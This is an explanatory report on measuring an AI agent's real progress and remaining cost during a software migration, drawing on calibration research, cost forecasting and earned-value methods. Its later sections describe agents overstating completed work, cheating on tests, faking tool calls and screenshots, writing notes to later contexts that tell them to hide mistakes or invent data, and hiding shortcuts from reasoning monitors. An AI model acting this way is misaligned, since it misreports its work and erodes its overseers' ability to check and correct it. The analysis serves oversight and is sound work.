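Suppose two agents each migrate 20 modules for a company, and 15 of each agent's modules work. Agent A gives every module a 75% chance of working. It is perfectly calibrated, because 75% do work, but it has no discrimination, because working and faulty modules get the same rating. If the company checks five of its modules at random, it will find 1.25 faulty ones on average. Agent B gives each working module a 99% chance and each faulty one 95%. It is badly calibrated, because its ratings average 98% when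 only 75% of its modules work. But its discrimination is perfect, so the company can find every faulty module by checking the five with the lowest ratings, which costs $75.

A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by stated probability:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |p_b − y_b|,

where n_b of the n predictions fall in bin b, p_b is their average stated probability and y_b is the share that came true. With ten equal bins, Agent A's error is 0 and Agent B's is 0.23. Discrimination is often measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Agent A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and Agent B scores 1.

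Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, measured both properties with Contexto, a word game that hides a target word and gives guesses an exact rank by their similarity to it. They used a language model in an evolutionary search, which keeps the best guesses and prompts the model for variations on them. With each guess, the model gave a probability that the guess would rank in the top 100. The experiment produced 12,249 of these self-reports, 11,976 of them for guesses that the game ranked.

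| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success | Overstated by a factor of | Median ECE | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 4.8 | 0.363 | 0.655 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 6.1 | 0.652 | 0.717 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 9.3 | 0.594 | 0.625 |

Gemma was the best at telling good guesses from bad ones, but also the worst calibrated. The search improved the guesses by keeping the best ones, but Pan and colleagues found no sign that this favoured accurate reports. They tested three fairly small models on one word game, and each report was about a single guess, so the company can't find the true number of modules by dividing 240 by 4.8.

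Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If guesses rated at 75% succeed 12% of the time, a principal with enough past results can read "75%" as "12%". Relabelling can't make the ratings better at separating successes from failures, and it is useless when the report never changes. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, ran a small pilot in which an agent repeatedly revised its work and judged each revision. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought no measured gain or made things worse. When software accepted every revision on the agent's word, the final version was 19% below the best one the agent had reached.

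### Correcting an estimate of completeness

Another repair is to attach an honest margin of error to the agent's estimate. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SeekerGym*, do this for agents that search for all the passages of a Wikipedia article or a survey paper. The true completeness *c* is the share of passages found, and the model's estimate of it is *ĉ*. Their method, conformal prediction, has five steps:

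1. Take articles whose full contents are known and keep a random subset of the passages from each, so that *c* is known. Kim and colleagues used 297 such collections from Wikipedia.
2. Show the model each collection and ask for its estimate *ĉ*.
3. Calculate each error, |*c* − *ĉ*|, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a margin that should hold 90% of the time, take the error in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With *n* = 297, this is the 269th smallest error. Call it *q*.
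5. For a new collection, report the range from *ĉ* − *q* to *ĉ* + *q*.

The guarantee assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the 297 old ones, as if someone had shuffled all 298 together. Its error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 298, so the chance that it is no larger than the 269th smallest old error is at least 269/298, or just over 90%. This holds even if the model estimates poorly, though the range will then be wide.

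The ranges were very wide, with a margin *q* of about 0.37 to 0.74 across the six models. Four of the six gave estimates less accurate than always guessing the average, and all of them tended to overestimate their progress when they had found almost nothing. If the best model's Wikipedia margin of 0.38 applied to the migration, a report of 60% complete could mean that anywhere from 22% to 98% of the work was done, or 88 to 392 modules. Kim and colleagues propose stopping a search once the lower end of the range passes a chosen threshold. With a margin of 0.38, the lower end cannot exceed 62%, so a threshold of 90% would never be reached.

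Exchangeability is also a demanding assumption. Random subsets satisfy it in the experiment, but a real agent tends to find the easy passages first, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the margins hold in real runs. The company would need a stock of similar migrations, stopped at various points and checked in full. Even then, the 90% is an average over all cases, so the range could fail often near the start of a job, where models are too optimistic, and less often later.

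### Telling good runs from bad ones

Before paying for more work, the company wants to know whether this run is likely to succeed. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, tested whether progress estimates indicate this. They trained three small Qwen models to buy products in a simulated online shop and had them estimate their progress before each action. For two of the models, the estimates, averaged over the steps of a run, were only 1.86 and 1.11 percentage points higher in successful runs than in failed ones. For the third, they were 0.01 points lower.

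A small gap between the estimates for successful and failed runs is natural early on, since a run that later fails may have made just as much progress by its third step. But this average also includes each run's last estimates, when the difference should be clear. The smallest model's estimates rose almost linearly with the number of steps in both successful and failed runs, so they reflected little more than how many steps it had taken.

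In the RePro training method, the model reassesses every step once the run is over and is rewarded partly on these second estimates. In them, the gap between successes and failures grew to between 6.37 and 31.62 points. However, the model already knew the outcome when it made these estimates, and it was instructed to end near 100% after a success. The estimates are useful for training, but they can't help a principal during a run.

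Asking an agent to report its progress can lower its success rate. In a pilot by Ma and colleagues, asking for a progress estimate before each action lowered DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's success rate from 57.4% to 53.5% and GPT-5.1's from 42.8% to 36.3%.

Larger models had similar trouble on 100 difficult coding tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) showed a second copy of the same model the record of a run at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and asked it to estimate the chance of success. GPT-5.2 Codex's average estimate fell from 67% to 47%, closer to its true success rate of 35%, and its calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.19. Its AUROC stayed at 0.53, barely better than chance, because it had become equally doubtful about successful and failed runs. Claude Opus 4.5 lost more confidence in the runs that succeeded (46 points) than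 in those that failed (38 points). Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC improved from 0.49 to 0.64. These models are about a year old and newer ones may do better, but the agent sounding less confident at module 240 than at module 100 is not enough reason alone for the company to abandon the migration.

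## Measuring spending and forecasting the cost that remains

The company can see from the meter what the migration has cost so far. The remaining cost is much harder to forecast because it depends on what the agent will do next and how much of the work it has really finished.

### What the platform records

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, break the price of one call to a Claude model into four parts:

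cost = new input × *r*₁ + output × *r*₂ + cache writes × *r*₃ + cache reads × *r*₄,

where each *r* is a price per token. New input is text that the model has not processed before, and output is text that it generates. The cache holds text that the model has already processed, so that later calls can reuse it at a discount. The prices are far apart. At the time of the study, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, $1.25 per million for new input and 12.5 cents per million for cached input.

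Subagents make model calls too, and the platform can price them the same way and add them to the same bill. Leaving them out could seriously understate spending, since subagents can use most of the tokens, as they did in the run that Pilditch and colleagues examined. Other costs are billed separately. A paid search tool may charge per query, and a cloud provider may charge by the hour for the machines that run the tests. The company can measure these costs without asking the agent, but it has to label each charge with the job it belongs to.

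### Why later steps cost more

The platform sends the model the whole history with every call, so the input keeps growing. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and every call adds 2,000. After *K* calls, the model has taken in

10,000 × *K* + 2,000 × *K*(*K* − 1)/2

tokens of input. That comes to 2.95 million for 50 calls and 10.9 million for 100, so doubling the number of calls multiplies the input by 3.7. Compaction interrupts this growth, but the cost per call then starts climbing again.

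Caching makes rereading cheaper, but agents reread so much that it can still be the largest cost. Bai and colleagues divided Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs into five phases, from setting up to closing out, and found that cache reads cost the most in every phase, despite having the lowest price per token.

A small problem can therefore be expensive when the context is long. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answered a question about a long document in its first call but could not save the answer because a file of that name already existed. The agent needed five more calls to replace the file and check the result, and each call reread about 130,000 tokens. The run used 787,465 tokens, 83% of them after the agent had its answer. In the migration, repairing a module at the end of a long session will likewise cost more than the same repair in a fresh one.

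### What the meter misses

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes an agent's internal budget, which is mostly the tokens it uses, from the external budget that its actions commit, such as money, time or stock. A token meter covers only the internal budget. If the agent starts a test server and fails to shut it down, the charge appears on the company's cloud account, perhaps weeks later.

Human time doesn't appear on the platform's bill either. Checking all 400 modules at $15 each would cost $6,000, three quarters of the agent's budget. Engineers may also have to undo bad changes, and if they do this after the migration has closed, the cost may be charged to another team. The forecasts below extend the $4,000 the platform has billed, so they leave out checking and cleanup. The company should add both costs to the forecast when it decides whether the migration is still worth $20,000.

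### The same task at different prices

Spending is a poor measure of progress. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. On average, a model's most expensive run on a problem cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem.

Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, agents reopened and re-edited the same files much more often. Models also used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was about 2 million tokens per problem for Kimi-K2 and under half a million for GPT-5. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models keep trying because they cannot reliably recognise a problem they can't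 solve.

Some of this variation averages out over a large job. If a module's cost typically differs from the average by half, the average cost over a batch of 60 will typically be off by only about 6%, as long as the modules' costs vary independently. The company can learn more from the cost of a batch than from that of any one module. But averaging does not remove an error that affects all the modules, such as a count that includes unfinished ones.

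### Asking the agent what it will spend

An agent can forecast its own costs poorly even though it can inspect the code and knows how it plans to proceed. In another part of their study, Bai and colleagues let each model explore the problem and then estimate how many tokens a solution would take. The correlation between estimated and actual use was never higher than 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low, especially for input. The prompt included a worked example with an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have anchored the guesses, but the underestimates became worse when the researchers removed it for two of the models.

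These estimates came before the work began. Lin and colleagues wanted to know whether agents forecast better once they are under way, so they recorded complete runs with no budget limit. They then showed the same model each run up to a given turn, together with the amount spent so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model had to give a lower and an upper bound or declare the task impossible. For runs that went on to succeed, an interval from *l* to *u* scored

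1 − (*u* − *l*)/*R*

if it contained the true remaining cost *R*, with a minimum of zero. An interval that missed *R* scored zero, as did "impossible". If the true remaining cost is $1,000, an interval of $800 to $1,200 scores 0.6. An interval of $500 to $1,500 is right but too vague to score anything, and $700 to $900 scores nothing because it is wrong.

The researchers tested five models on SWE-bench coding tasks, a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required searching, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space. In all 20 pairings of model and task, the intervals that missed were more often too low than too high. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after they had used 60% of the budget. Most of their warnings came in the last fifth of the run.

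The warnings were still useful. Lin and colleagues worked out what would have happened if a program had stopped each run at the first "impossible":

| Model | SWE-bench intervals that contained the true cost | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | "Impossible" answers during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% | 124 of 215 | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 123 of 221 | 55.7% | 2.8% |
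| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 101 of 183 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.5% | 140 of 306 | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

Stopping at "impossible" would have lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because it would have ended some runs that later succeeded. The company should still take an "impossible" from its agent seriously, since these models rarely gave that answer in successful runs. A low forecast is much weaker evidence, because the models gave low forecasts in both successful and failed runs.

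Newer models may forecast better, but success at the tasks correlated only weakly with forecasting skill (about 0.35), so a more capable agent won't necessarily forecast its own costs better. Training helped a small Qwen model, though its intervals for the puzzle still contained the true cost only 47% of the time. Models trained to forecast on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their score.

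Asking also costs money, which the savings in the table do not include. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, questions about future spending used an average of 166,000 tokens per run, while the work itself used 134,000.

### Forecasting from the record of the run

TokenCast, a system built by Ouyang and colleagues, forecasts token use without querying a language model. It divides a run into segments of one or more calls and describes each segment by the number of calls (*n*), the amount by which the context grows (*g*), and the number of tokens used beyond those needed to reread the starting context *n* times (*b*). A segment that starts with a context of *L* tokens therefore uses *nL* + *b* tokens.

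When segment B follows segment A, the two together have

*n* = *n*_A + *n*_B,  *g* = *g*_A + *g*_B,  *b* = *b*_A + *b*_B + *n*_B · *g*_A.

The last term counts the tokens that B rereads, since each of B's calls includes the text that A added. Suppose A starts with 10,000 tokens, makes three calls, adds 6,000 tokens to the context and uses 40,000 in total, so *b*_A is 10,000. B then makes five calls from a starting context of 16,000 and uses 95,000 tokens, so *b*_B is 15,000. The combined *b* is 10,000 + 15,000 + 5 × 6,000 = 55,000. Eight calls at 10,000 tokens plus 55,000 makes 135,000, which matches the sum of the two segments.

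The forecast itself takes five steps:

1. Fit statistical models, made up of many small decision trees, to finished runs whose costs are known.
2. During a new run, collect what the record shows so far, such as tokens per call, test results, tool errors and the items left on the agent's to-do list.
3. Forecast the remaining tokens in two ways. One model predicts the total directly. Others predict *n*, *g* and *b* for the next segment and for everything after it, and the rule above combines them.
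4. Use a further model, trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, to turn the two forecasts into one.
5. Add the tokens already used, and repeat after each call.

In one code repair, the forecast total started at 195,000 tokens. It rose to 282,000 when the agent failed to reproduce the fault, and fell to 252,000 after the agent found a workaround. The run ended at 243,000.

Ouyang and colleagues compared TokenCast with four other methods on 11,712 runs, covering six models and four sets of tasks. Its average error was 14.5% lower than that of the best alternative in each comparison. This figure combines forecasts for whole tasks with forecasts for single calls, which matter less to a principal. For whole tasks, TokenCast was 2.2% worse than the best alternative before the work began and 27.8% better once it was under way. With GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, its forecasts during the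 run were still off by 28% of the average remaining cost, compared with 44% for the agent's own estimates.

The researchers also tested TokenCast as a way to enforce a budget. They replayed 288 recorded runs under seven spending caps and stopped a run as soon as its forecast total exceeded the cap. They compared this with letting every run continue until it finished or hit the cap. Both policies let the same share of runs reach their recorded end, but TokenCast used 21.3% fewer tokens on average because it stopped many runs before they hit the cap. The saving was 34.6% under the tightest cap and 7.8% under the loosest. However, a run could reach its recorded end without solving the problem, and GPT-5.4 had solved only about two fifths of the problems in these runs.

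The company would need records of similar work to use such a system. On an unfamiliar type of task, TokenCast's mid-run error was 47% larger than the error in the agent's own estimates. After TokenCast was trained on 20 tasks of the new type, its error was 15% smaller than the agent's. If the company treated each module as a task, it could collect those 20 examples early in the migration.

TokenCast still depends partly on the agent's honesty, because the to-do list is one of the most influential inputs to its mid-run forecasts. An agent that ticks off unfinished items could make the forecast too low. A more basic problem is that TokenCast predicts what the agent will spend before it stops, for whatever reason. If the agent is going to quit with 100 modules broken and report success, a perfect forecast would give the cost of that outcome. The company wants to know the cost of 400 working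 modules, so it needs a method that accounts for how much work is done.

### Earned value

Managers of large construction and defence projects have long used a method called earned value to measure spending and forecast the remaining cost. GAO's *What EVM Is*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's cost estimating guide, gives the example of a contract to lay four miles of railway track in four weeks for $4 million. After three weeks, the contractor has laid one mile and spent $2 million. At that rate, the track will cost $8 million, twice the budget, even though the contractor has spent less than planned so far.

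The value of work done, or earned value, is the amount that the plan allotted to the work now finished. Let *P* be the whole planned budget, *V* the value of work done and *M* the money spent. The ratio *V*/*M* shows how much planned work each dollar has bought. If the remaining work goes at the same rate, then

forecast total = *M* + (*P* − *V*) / (*V*/*M*) = *P* / (*V*/*M*).

In the migration, *P* is $8,000 and *M* is $4,000. The agent reports migrating 240 modules, which the plan valued at $20 each, so *V* is $4,800. Each dollar has apparently bought $1.20 of planned work. The forecast total cost is $8,000/1.2, or $6,667, which leaves $2,667 to spend.

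Now suppose the company audits a sample of the modules and estimates that only 180 of the 240 are sound. *V* falls to $3,600 and the ratio to 0.9. The forecast total is now $8,889, with $4,889 still to spend.

| Sound modules | Cost of each so far | Forecast total | Still to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | $16.67 | $6,667 | $2,667 |
| 220 | $18.18 | $7,273 | $3,273 |
| 200 | $20.00 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
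| 180 | $22.22 | $8,889 | $4,889 |
| 150 | $26.67 | $10,667 | $6,667 |

Metered spending is $4,000 in every row and is correct to the cent. The rows differ only because of the number of sound modules. Reducing that number by a quarter, from 240 to 180, raises the forecast total by a third and the remaining cost by 83%, which turns the expected saving of $1,333 into an overrun of $889.

To stay within budget, the company would have to complete the remaining 220 modules for $4,000, or $18.18 each, after the first 180 cost $22.22 each. GAO's *Project Future Performance* recommends this kind of comparison for judging a contractor's own forecast and warns that such forecasts tend to be optimistic. Unless the agent can show why the remaining modules will cost less, the company should expect an overrun, and it will need a rule for deciding whether to continue.

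### Uneven modules

The formula assumes that the remaining work will cost as much, relative to its planned value, as the finished work did. This is unlikely to hold if the modules differ but are all priced at $20. Suppose all 240 reported modules are sound, but the agent did the easy ones first. A fairer plan would have allotted $15 to each of these and $27.50 to each of the other 160, for the same total of $8,000. The value of work done is then $3,600, and the forecast total is $8,889. This is the same overrun that would result if the modules were average and the agent's report were false.

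Setting different prices in advance is difficult because people are not very good at predicting what an agent will find hard. In a study by Bai and colleagues, 11.1% of the problems that experts expected to take over an hour used fewer tokens than the average 15-minute problem. The company could instead have the agent migrate a random sample of modules first, so that the early costs represent the whole job. It should also set the prices itself before the work starts. GAO's *EVM Process* warns that putting too much of the budget into early tasks can hide problems until it is too late to correct them, and an agent that drew up its own plan could budget this way even by accident.

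The company also has to decide when to credit a module's $20. Giving partial credit for a module that is "80% done" would mean relying on the agent's unverified estimates again. For small pieces of work, GAO describes a stricter rule that gives no credit until the piece is complete. The company should use this rule and count a module only when it works.

### Costs that rise towards the end

Even with accurate counts, the formula's forecast tends to be too low. According to GAO, the ratio of value to spending usually worsens as a project nears completion, so a forecast based on the ratio so far is close to a best case. *Analyzing Stability of Estimates at Completion* (2025) examined 27 contracts and found that the forecast stayed below the final cost for most of the work. The forecast came within 10% of the final cost only when the contracts were about 70% complete, later than the 50% to 55%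 in earlier studies. Large contracts may be a poor guide to a software migration, but a migration with 180 sound modules out of 400 is only 45% complete, too early to rely on the forecast by any of these findings.

This mistake has been expensive before, on the A-12, a US military aircraft programme that was cancelled. Christensen and Heise recount that a critic faulted the programme's manager for treating such a forecast as an upper limit when it was really a lower limit. The Pentagon then began to require a specific justification for any lower forecast. The company could require the same of its agent if the agent predicts less than $4,889.

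Basing the forecast on recent costs can make it more accurate. GAO reports that in the middle of a project, a three-month average predicts final cost better than a six- or twelve-month average. Suppose the 60 faulty modules are all in the agent's last two batches. Those batches then produced 60 sound modules for $2,000, or $33.33 each. At that rate, the remaining 220 would cost $7,333 instead of $4,889. The company should therefore record which batch each faulty module came from.

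### Work that has to be done again

Rework is one reason projects slow down near the end. Faulty work counts as finished until someone discovers the fault, and then it rejoins the work that remains. Cooper (1993), in *The rework cycle*, calls one result the "90 percent syndrome", in which a company reports a project as 90% complete when the true figure may be 70%. *The Liar's Club* (2003) describes a chip project that was 73% complete at its original deadline in week 39. Progress then slowed by half, and the project finished in week 69. These figures come from human teams, so overstated progress is not unique to AI agents.

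The formula prices the 60 faulty modules at $22.22 each, as if the agent had never touched them. Some may need only a small correction, but others may cost more than a fresh start because the agent has to find the fault and undo changes that other modules now depend on. If the faulty modules cost half as much as new ones, the remaining bill is about $4,220, and if they cost 50% more, it is about $5,560. GAO suggests budgeting for expected rework as a separate item. This would also let the company see what the repairs cost, which it couldn't do from a single total for the remaining work.

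## Why training can reward overstated reports

The company's forecasts depend on how many modules are really finished, and the agent's count may be too high because of how it was trained. Developers train agents partly by rewarding work that looks successful, and an overstated report can make failed work look successful.

In reinforcement learning, the developer has a model attempt a task several times. A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, scores each attempt. Software then adjusts the model to make its behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely and its behaviour in the low-scoring ones less likely. The developer repeats this over a huge number of tasks. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says its reasoning models learn through this process to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. But the adjustment depends only on the score. If the grader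 mistakes a failure for a success, training reinforces whatever the agent did to produce that impression.

### When a false claim pays

Suppose an agent in training has to migrate a module that depends on a missing library. It makes ten attempts and fails every time. It claims success in six of its reports and admits failure in the other four. The grader gives a reward of 1 to each of the four false claims it misses, 0 to each of the two it catches, and 0.1 to each admission.

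The average score is 0.44. A common training method reinforces attempts that score above the average and discourages those that score below it, in proportion to the difference. The four undetected false claims each score 0.56 above the average and the two detected ones 0.44 below, for a net push of 1.36 towards false claims. The four admissions each score 0.34 below, for a push of 1.36 away from admitting failure. The agent therefore learns to make more false claims, even though the grader caught a third of them.

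More generally, let a false claim earn 1 if the grader misses it and −*c* if the grader catches it, and let *d* be the chance of catching it. The expected reward for a false claim is

(1 − *d*) × 1 − *d* × *c* = 1 − *d*(1 + *c*).

If an honest admission of failure earns *r*, the false claim pays when 1 − *d*(1 + *c*) is greater than *r*, or

*d* < (1 − *r*)/(1 + *c*).

The table shows the share of false claims that a grader must catch to make them unprofitable.

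| Reward for admitting failure (*r*) | No penalty (*c* = 0) | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 22.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

A heavy penalty is a poor substitute for careful grading because graders also reject some true claims. If a grader wrongly rejects 10% of true claims and the penalty is 9, a true claim of success earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average. An agent that had finished the work would then do better to say that it had failed and collect 0.1. Developers can instead raise *r*, the idea behind training agents to confess, but an agent that earns nearly as much for admitting failure as for succeeding has little reason to try hard.

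The same arithmetic suggests that false claims should be most common on hard tasks. Take an agent that completes a share *p* of its tasks. If it always claims success, it outscores an agent that admits its failures by an average of

(1 − *p*) × [1 − *d*(1 + *c*) − *r*].

With *d* = 1/3, *c* = 0 and *r* = 0.1, the advantage is 0.03 per task when the agent completes 95% of them and 0.40 when it completes 30%. Smyth and colleagues similarly argue, without the algebra, that harder or more tedious tasks take more effort to complete, while claiming to have completed them still takes little.

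The company doesn't know what values of *d*, *c* and *r* its agent's developer used, but it can guess where *d* was low. An automated test can easily catch a module that doesn't build, but few graders can tell whether an agent read every configuration file before approving it. The company should therefore be more sceptical when the agent describes how carefully it worked than when it reports a result that a test could contradict.

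### Selection without an intention to deceive

An agent can overstate its progress without wanting to deceive anyone. Training selects behaviour, and an agent may claim success only because similar claims were followed by high scores during training.

A behaviour can even spread without affecting the score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that had no effect on the reward became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. Confident summaries could spread in the same way. If an agent writes confidently when its work goes well, training will reinforce the confidence along with the work, and the agent may then write confidently about work that went badly.

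Smyth and colleagues point to a related problem with giving a single score to a whole run. An agent that migrates 58 modules but reports 60 may well deserve a high score, but that score also reinforces the false count.

In the simulation, a trait that no attempt displayed could neither spread nor shrink. This could be a problem for honesty if agents hardly ever admit failure at the start of training, because the grader then has few admissions to reward. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) describes training small language models on a puzzle game with known correct answers. When the right action was rare, a training run learned it either everywhere or not at all. The chance of learning it was about even when the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action won was roughly 35.

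Overstated reports could also arise even if the grader never made a mistake. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training tasks may have been easy enough for agents to complete everything they reported. An agent that learned to finish the work and one that learned to report finished work would then have behaved identically in training. They would differ only later, on a job such as a 400-module migration. The developer would have needed harder tasks rather than better detection, because there would have been no false claims to detect.

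### Measurements on o3

The best experimental evidence that reinforcement learning changes whom a model tries to satisfy comes from OpenAI's o3. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions saved at different points in a training run for capability, with no safety training, to find out whether the model was "reward-seeking", meaning that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't show this, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

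The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy of a saved version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Both copies then took a coding test in which the agent must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can complete the task only by breaking the promise.

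| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly wanted completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the agent had to falsify a regulatory report to avoid bad consequences, gave a similar result. The difference was small for the early version and large for the late one.

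Højmark and colleagues also tested whether later versions of the model were more easily swayed by anything they read. They invented more documents, this time about harmless matters of coding style, in which the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law disagreed about choices such as single or double quotation marks. They then compared four saved versions on 14 sets of coding tasks. As training went on, the model sided more and more with the grader, while its choices between the other three changed comparatively little. The researchers also considered whether later versions remembered the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so had more chances to recall them, but concluded that neither could adequately explain the result.

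The shift towards the grader was clear on short Python problems and in the promise test, but smaller and less certain on two other sets of tasks that the researchers examined closely. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports no such effect when the method was tried on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The o3 result shows that a large training run can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but not that every run does. The result also comes from unreleased versions without safety training, so the company can't apply the 87% figure to the agent it hires.

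Learning to cheat on tests apparently made two models more responsive to the grader in general. Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. When the grader's supposed preferences on one point of style were reversed, the original model's choices moved towards them by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version's by 86. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15.

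### Observations from very hard tasks

Outside such experiments, people have seen agents behave as the arithmetic would lead us to expect. Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research describes agents that stop early, claim to have finished, play down problems, and often seem to be trying to make sloppy work look good, mostly on large or difficult tasks. Smyth and colleagues summarise his diagnosis as optimising for "apparent success" instead of actual success or honesty. Greenblatt writes from his own experience, which can reveal a pattern but can't establish how common it is or whether reward caused it.

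METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, has seen the same pattern. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside AI companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participating. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks and documented 44 incidents of overreach or deception, including a faked screenshot. Smyth and colleagues add that METR found agents fabricating accomplishments or presenting them misleadingly. The 44 incidents can't provide a rate because METR collected them from companies' public documents, private disclosures and its own tests, as it explains in a June progress report (METR, 2026).

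METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent framework. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about secret tests. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A training grader that failed to notice the cheating would count it as success and reward the model for it.

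Agents can also tamper with the evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat an automated evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts clearly contained faked tool calls. Such tampering reduces *d* in the formula, so a developer who estimates *d* from cases where agents did not try to hide a false claim will overestimate it.

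### A prediction about more varied training

Training on a wider range of tasks may not solve the problem. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several AI organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what earns reward.

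Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts, split evenly across 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. With 1,000 environments, that limit falls to 10. In both cases, a strategy of finding out what the grader checks and supplying it can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts. *Physics of RL*, a toy model of the same problem, leads to a similar hypothesis. In that model, enough variety in the environments lets reward-seeking dominate after training even if it was very rare at the start.

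Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on real training runs, but the effect of variety on reward-seeking is still a prediction. The o3 results don't settle it because they compare earlier and later points in one run, not runs with more and less variety. If the prediction is right, developers face a difficult choice, because harder and more varied tasks would expose agents that had learned only to report finished work but also give reward-seeking agents more practice.

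### GPT-5.6 Sol's notes to itself

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehaviour by its models, all from research or training. One involved the summaries that carry a long task from one context window to the next. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol used these summaries to instruct its later contexts to hide mistakes. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) quotes one instruction, "Be transparent only if asked", and another that began "do not mention" and referred to a possible concern. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the model wrote instructions to invent missing data without disclosing it.

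OpenAI gave no exact count for Sol, saying only that this happened "many" times. The count of 27 summaries in the same disclosure is for a different case, in which an unreleased model from the Astra family told itself to ignore its constraints.

Reward could have led Sol to write its notes. If a later context followed the instruction, and the grader missed the mistake and gave the run a high score, training would have reinforced the note along with everything else in the run. The disclosure can't confirm this because it covers only what the model did, not what would have happened under a different grader. It does show that an overstated final report can originate in an earlier context where the model had already detected the problem. The company would benefit from reading its agent's summaries, because they are short and an instruction to hide something would be much easier to find there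 than in the full transcript.

In another of the six cases, a requirement meant to make reports checkable backfired. Forlini describes a model that answered a question by running its own code, but its instructions called for a web citation, so it uploaded a file to the web and cited that.

### Penalties for openness

If a developer has the grader read a model's written reasoning and deduct points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them.

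Either way, the model will mention fewer shortcuts in its reasoning, so anyone who monitors only the reasoning may conclude that the penalty is working. If the model still takes shortcuts but no longer writes about them, the developer has lost a way to catch them.

In the formula, the penalty makes openness less rewarding and can also lower *d*. A principal who reacts to every admitted problem with a complaint or a budget cut may create a similar incentive, at least for an agent that adjusts to what its principal seems to want. METR makes a related point about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose open misbehavior it found somewhat reassuring. It credited OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, because such training would have pressured the model to hide its intentions. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

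### Other explanations

Agents might overstate their work even if no grader had ever rewarded them for overstating it. Three other explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

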